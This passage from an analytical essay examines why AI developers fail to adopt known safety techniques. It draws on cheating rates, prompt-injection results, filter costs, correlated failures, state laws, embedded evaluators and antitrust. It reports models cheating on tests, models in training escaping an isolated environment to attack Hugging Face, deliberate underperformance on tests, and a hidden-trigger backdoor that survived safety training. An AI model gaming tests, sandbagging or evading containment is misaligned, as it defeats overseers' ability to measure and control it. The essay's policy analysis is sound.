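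Thaman's comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek supports the idea that training affects how often models cheat. The models had the same design and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding successful answers, and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. The rest of their later training also differed, so Thaman could not isolate the effect of the rewards.

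None of this proves that the developers of the worst models neglected a known fix. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and a less capable model may cheat more because it gets stuck more often. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more or less. OpenAI and Anthropic may also rely on methods they haven't published, which other companies could not have used. To settle this, someone would need to know which methods each developer used on each model, and then compare models that are otherwise similar.

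Gray Swan also has a possible conflict of interest. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A developer that bought one might have learned what kinds of cheating to look for, although Gray Swan keeps the questions in its public tests secret.

A low cheating rate in one set of tests does not mean that a developer has solved the problem. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five leading models it had tested on computer security tasks cheated. Thaman found no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tested each model on only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Thaman also found that models that rarely cheated on standard tasks cheated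 more on harder ones.

OpenAI, whose models lead Gray Swan's table, also had one of the year's most serious incidents. In early July 2026 it discovered that models in training had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months. According to Rogero, OpenAI withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had an isolated test environment in place as a safeguard, but it failed.

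### Open-weight models and small developers

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and people who have downloaded it can change or remove its safeguards. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty version of GPT-4o, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw a faulty version from people who already have it. Safety work before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one that stays on the developer's computers.

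The open-weight models did poorly in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that the success rate over 15 attacks was 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two lowest rates, 2.3% and 2.5%, were for Gemini 4 models. If these figures are the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks succeeds, a single attack on the Nvidia model would succeed about 17% of the time.

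Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money cannot explain its model's result. Google's newest models resisted prompt injection best but were clearly worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating. So a company may be ahead on one hazard and behind on another, and a single safety grade would hide this.

There is much less evidence about small developers. Most of them build products on a large company's model and inherit whatever safeguards it has. But the large company does not decide which databases the product can change or whether anyone backs them up.

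A 2025 survey by the software company Credo AI and the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. That figure is probably too high for small developers, because members of such an association tend to work at organisations that already take the subject seriously. "Working on governance" could mean anything from writing a policy to testing every release. Nobody appears to have published a survey based on visits to a random sample of small AI developers to record which techniques they use.

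### What safeguards cost

The computing needed for a sycophancy test would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. In April 2025 it charged customers $10 for every million tokens that GPT-4o produced, a token being about three-quarters of an English word. At that price, a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would have cost $5, and using another model to grade them would have added a few dollars. Staff would have needed time to set up the test, but the bigger burden would have been the delay if a bad result had forced OpenAI to retrain the model.

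Filters that check every request use more computing because they run all the time. In early 2025 Anthropic published results for a filter designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an automated test, the filter cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. About a year later, Anthropic reported that a newer version added only about 1% to the computing needed and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests.

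For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the older filter would add $237 million in computing costs and the newer one about $10 million. If the company handled 100 million requests a day, the older filter would wrongly refuse about 380,000 of them and the newer one about 50,000. Anthropic designed and measured both filters itself, and other companies' costs may differ. But a developer that reasonably rejected the older filter over its cost would have had much less reason to reject the newer one.

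Crude safeguards can refuse far more. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Röttger's team chose the questions to provoke such refusals, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's. Still, a developer who had seen Llama 2's answers might understandably have doubted that a safe model could also be useful.

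The losses from delaying a release are harder to estimate. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and a competitor could release several models in that time. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. How much this promise delays releases depends on how often they fail such a check and how long the repairs take, and OpenAI gives neither figure in its account.

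## What do these cases imply for spreading AI safety techniques?

On 6 October 2021, Buck Shlegeris proposed a simple model in which an AI lab will use a safety technique when the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. He was then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on such techniques, and was answering readers' questions in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*.

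Pressure to adopt a safety technique can come from a lab's leaders, employees, investors and customers, or from regulators. A technique can be inconvenient because it needs unfamiliar software, adds steps to a complicated process, or requires work the lab is bad at. For example, Shlegeris thought that machine-learning researchers underused methods involving human raters because raters are annoying to deal with.

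For example, if pressure made a company willing to spend up to 5% more on computing, it would reject the older of Anthropic's two weapons filters, which added 23.7% to computing costs, and accept the newer one, which added about 1%.

Shlegeris described three ways in which labs might fail to use a good technique, and each resembles an older case.

| Failure | Older case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
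| The lab did not care, because there was hardly any pressure | Ferry managers refused door lights that cost very little | A law, a penalty or a customer who insists |
| The lab cared somewhat, but the technique was too inconvenient | Farmers had trouble finding roll bars for old tractors | A ready-made kit, or someone to do the work |
| The technique was not competitive, so even strong pressure might fail | Railways resisted train control that cost 20 times what it saved | A cheaper technique, or a rule that binds every competitor |

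Shlegeris said the first failure would be fairly surprising, because campaigners could probably persuade the existing labs to take easy steps against a risk of human extinction. The ferry case gives a reason to doubt this, since the managers also faced a deadly risk with a cheap remedy and answered the captains with jokes.

The model also leaves out several causes of non-use, because it treats a lab as one person who knows about the technique and decides whether to use it. Equifax was under enough pressure to order that systems be patched within 48 hours, but the order did not reach the people who ran the portal. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but the people approving updates had no test for it. More pressure on top managers would not necessarily have fixed either problem.

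### The case for spreading existing techniques

In a 2021 session, Shlegeris guessed that perhaps 30% of the risk from AI accidents came from situations in which researchers had more or less solved the problem but labs did not use the solution. Shlegeris also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 25%. If accidents made up all of that risk, unused solutions would account for about 7.5 percentage points, and if accidents made up only part of it, they would account for less. These were quick guesses, but a risk of that size would justify a good deal of work on getting labs to adopt known solutions.

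Casper (2025) argues in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their time. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the practices work. If few developers followed them, the people responsible would probably not have been following them even if the practices were useless. The same reasoning applies to the aircraft that crashed without a ground-proximity warning system.

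Recent incidents support Casper's view better. Without any new scientific discovery, Replit could have separated its customers' live databases from the copies its agent worked on, and X could have blocked many of Grok's sexualised images before launch.

Developers could spread techniques like these by sharing what they do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to develop common safety practices. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, the forum does not send teams to inspect its members. Procedures for reporting incidents are easier to share than detailed accounts of how a lab detects attempts to build weapons, which could help people evade detection.

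Ready-made tools can make safety techniques less inconvenient to use. Redwood planned to try techniques on a small scale and solve the practical problems, so that a lab could adopt a method that already worked and get help from people who had used it. Shlegeris also suggested a yearly fire drill, in which researchers would apply their best set of techniques to the most capable models available to learn which steps were still difficult before anyone needed them urgently.

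Most small developers and the businesses that use their products do not train large models, so they need different help from the companies that do. A cybersecurity practitioner argues in *The factory gate fallacy* that safety work has to happen wherever people deploy AI, as well as where they build it. For a firm of six people, the most useful help is probably a safe default. A coding agent that cannot change a live database until the customer grants permission protects even customers who have never read any safety advice.

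Spreading a safety technique can also do harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from a release and its customers would gain another $100 million. An accident would cost $2 billion, of which the developer would pay a tenth. If the chance of an accident is 60%, the developer's expected loss of $120 million exceeds its earnings, so it holds the system back. A technique that halves the risk cuts that expected loss to $60 million, so the developer releases the system. Society then gains $200 million but loses an expected $600 million.

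The example assumes the developer is willing to hold back a risky system. If it would have released the system anyway, halving the risk is a pure gain. Guest and colleagues also warn that safety work can create false confidence, speed up the development of more capable systems, or make a model more useful to people who want to do harm. They still expect the benefits to be large if governments and funders take precautions, such as outside audits and the power to block a release.

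### The case that there is too little to spread

Those who worry most about very capable AI often reply that nobody has a fix for the gravest risks. In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about such risks for two decades, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They reported in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk.

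They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid those it still can't detect. The frameworks deal mostly with the first task. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it did not understand the danger well enough. Oil companies, by contrast, investigate accidents and near misses to identify risks they had not expected, then document each one with a plan or a manager's signature.

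A test can also miss a model's abilities, especially if the model performs badly on purpose. Collman and colleagues therefore object to companies treating a passed test as proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If they are right, every lab could adopt the best current tests and still release a dangerous model.

Their evidence is stronger against the frameworks than against the techniques. A company that publishes no estimate of the remaining risk leaves open whether its methods are adequate. Publishing an estimate would not settle the question. Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

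Using several techniques at once might compensate for the weakness of each, but less so if they tend to fail in the same circumstances, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, that chance is 10%.

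Even a small overlap in the techniques' weaknesses greatly raises the chance that they all fail. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, such as a model clever enough to deceive every overseer, the chance of total failure is at least 1%. That is at least 100 million times the chance if the techniques failed independently. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not lower the 1% minimum.

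Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses overlap. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Several standard safety training methods did not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination.

The safety techniques that are easiest to adopt, such as training on human feedback, fit into the way labs already build models. A technique that fails under different conditions from these may require a different kind of model, which would make it much less convenient. A campaign that measured its success by the number of techniques in use would therefore tend to favour the easy ones, even where they added little protection.

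Dung and Mai also list unwillingness to pay for safety among the weaknesses that safety techniques share. Even a brilliant new method will fail if labs refuse to use it. The chance that a technique provides protection is the chance that it exists multiplied by the chance that labs use it. If the first is 40% and the second is 50%, the chance of protection is 20%. Raising the first by ten percentage points gives 25%, while raising the second by the same amount gives 24%. Working on the lower chance is usually better, unless the other is much easier to raise.

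For sexualised images and deleted databases, fixes exist and the bigger problem is getting them adopted. For an AI system that can outwit its supervisors, whether a fix exists is at least as doubtful as whether it would be used. One of Casper's critics made a similar point about laboratories that study dangerous viruses without the strictest precautions, arguing that their carelessness does not make inventing the precautions a waste of time. In the critic's view, some people should invent precautions, others should make them cheap, and others should press laboratories to use them.

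### Making the rest of society more resilient

A third group would put more effort into limiting the damage when safeguards fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended, only part of the answer. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so some users will have models without safeguards. A hospital that has patched its computers and kept backups is better protected whether its attacker uses a model with strong safeguards, a model with its safeguards removed, or no model at all.

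Resilience may be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience". However, the $25 billion commitment that the foundation announced in October 2025 also covered health research, and pledged money may not be spent. Comparing the sum with spending on alignment would also require deciding whether ordinary computer security and public health count as resilience.

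The bigger problem is that resilience also depends on adoption. Much of it consists of known fixes, such as patches, backups and second login checks, which organisations have been slow to adopt. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that people and organisations change more slowly than technology. If so, resilience will also come slowly, which is a reason to start early and not rely on it alone.

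### How far the comparison with older industries holds

AI changes much faster than tractors or railways. On the adoption curve used earlier, with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, a fix that starts with 1% of users reaches only 2.7% after two years. If new kinds of model made an AI safety technique obsolete after two years, hardly anyone would have used it. To reach 80% in that time, its growth rate would have to be six times as high.

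AI safety techniques might spread faster than the fixes in these cases, because a company that runs its own model can change it for everyone at once. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI itself spreads slowly in uses where safety is critical, so delays in adopting safety techniques may be less of a problem in hospitals or power stations. Neither point is much reassurance about a new chatbot that reaches hundreds of millions of people in its first week.

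The small number of leading AI developers should make persuasion easier. Tractor safety campaigners had to reach the owners of millions of tractors, but only 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But if one careless company can cause a catastrophe, near-universal adoption is not enough. If each of 12 companies independently had a 95% chance of using a technique, the chance that all of them used it would be only 54%. Far more businesses also deploy AI than train the largest models.

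Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI safety techniques than it was for chemical hazards, which companies could often look up in a handbook. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry if faster development is dangerous, but the same secrecy could keep a useful safety method inside one company, in which case it would not count as a known fix for anyone else under the definition used here.

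The older cases offer no close parallel to the copying of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded or stolen model can give the altered copy to thousands of others, while a farmer who removes a roll bar makes only one tractor more dangerous. Spreading safety techniques among responsible developers does nothing about those copies. Protecting the weights from theft and deciding carefully which models to release openly would help more.

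The older industries also learned mainly from accidents. American nuclear companies set up a system for inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island, and Congress required positive train control weeks after the Chatsworth collision. Nobody could learn from a first major AI failure that caused human extinction. Collman and colleagues point out that leading AI companies themselves talk about extinction, whereas even a terrible failure in the older industries does limited damage.

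Smaller failures may provide warnings. Shlegeris considered it very important whether most problems of very powerful AI would appear in miniature in weaker systems, because if they did, ordinary researchers would solve many of them for practical reasons. The GPT-4o update suggests that some problems do appear early. But warnings help only if people act on them, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as normal. A clean record also doesn't prove that the risk is low. If 100 releases passed without a catastrophe, the chance of one at each release could still be as high as 3%.

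### State laws with a size threshold

Two American state laws put direct pressure on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which uses a similar revenue threshold, takes effect in January 2027.

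These laws address the first failure in Shlegeris's model, a lack of pressure, though the fines are small. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Embarrassment and lawsuits may worry such companies more than the fines. The laws also let developers largely choose which techniques to put in their frameworks, so a company can comply without using a particular known fix.

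The revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork they might struggle with, and most of them do not train the most capable models. But a firm's revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous its models are. With chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rent for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. A start-up with rich investors could pay that before it earned anything. It would still have some duties under the California law, such as reporting serious incidents, but would not have to publish a framework.

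Firms that build products on other companies' models mostly fall outside both laws. Requiring them to publish a framework would do little to help, because their most likely problems are not knowing about safety techniques and not having enough staff. American farm safety rules left a similar gap by exempting most small farms from enforcement, but in Victoria a rebate combined with a legal requirement did reach small operators.

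### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

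OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A similar review in 2025 might have revealed that OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

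Embedded evaluators are best suited to finding knowledge that hasn't reached the people who need it and safeguards that exist only on paper. They can check whether a researcher's warning reached the person approving a release, or whether staff ran a test promised in the framework. Equifax lacked this kind of check. Embedded evaluators can also examine models during training, whereas outsiders who test only the finished model are too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

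Critics doubt that the evaluators have enough independence or access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily.

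METR's November report gives both sides some support. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, which is more than an evaluator controlled by the company could do. But readers cannot check conclusions that rest largely on the removed evidence. The nuclear institute had similar limits. Its criticism of Peach Bottom achieved little until the federal regulator shut the plant, and no regulator plays that role for METR.

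The evaluators also have less freedom than nuclear inspectors to pass good methods from one company to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may see a technique at one that the other lacks. If the technique is confidential, METR presumably cannot share it. The companies could change this by agreeing in advance on which kinds of safety information evaluators may share.

### Antitrust law and cooperation

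Competition can keep each lab from adopting a safety technique that all of them would accept together. Suppose a technique costs a lab 10% of its revenue if it acts alone, because customers move to faster rivals, but only 2% if every lab uses it. If the pressure to adopt it is worth 5% of revenue to each lab, none will go first, but all would adopt it together. An agreement would solve the problem, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

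On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged agreement took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of the other companies responded favourably. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

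*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. Sharing a sycophancy test or a method for separating databases is different, because it does not require any company to offer less or release later. A promise by every lab to delay models that fail the test would be closer to what the plaintiffs object to. The lawsuit may still make company lawyers nervous about harmless exchanges, particularly before a court has ruled.

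Antitrust law can also help a known fix spread. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on pollution control, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. An antitrust waiver for AI labs would therefore need to let them share safety methods and agree on minimum precautions without letting them agree to hold back better ones.

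A waiver would mainly help with techniques that are too costly for one lab to adopt alone. It would do little for a lab that does not care, or for a small developer that has never heard of the technique. A law requiring every competitor to take the same precaution would remove the disadvantage of going first, with no need for a private agreement, but lawmakers would have to choose a precaution specific enough to enforce.
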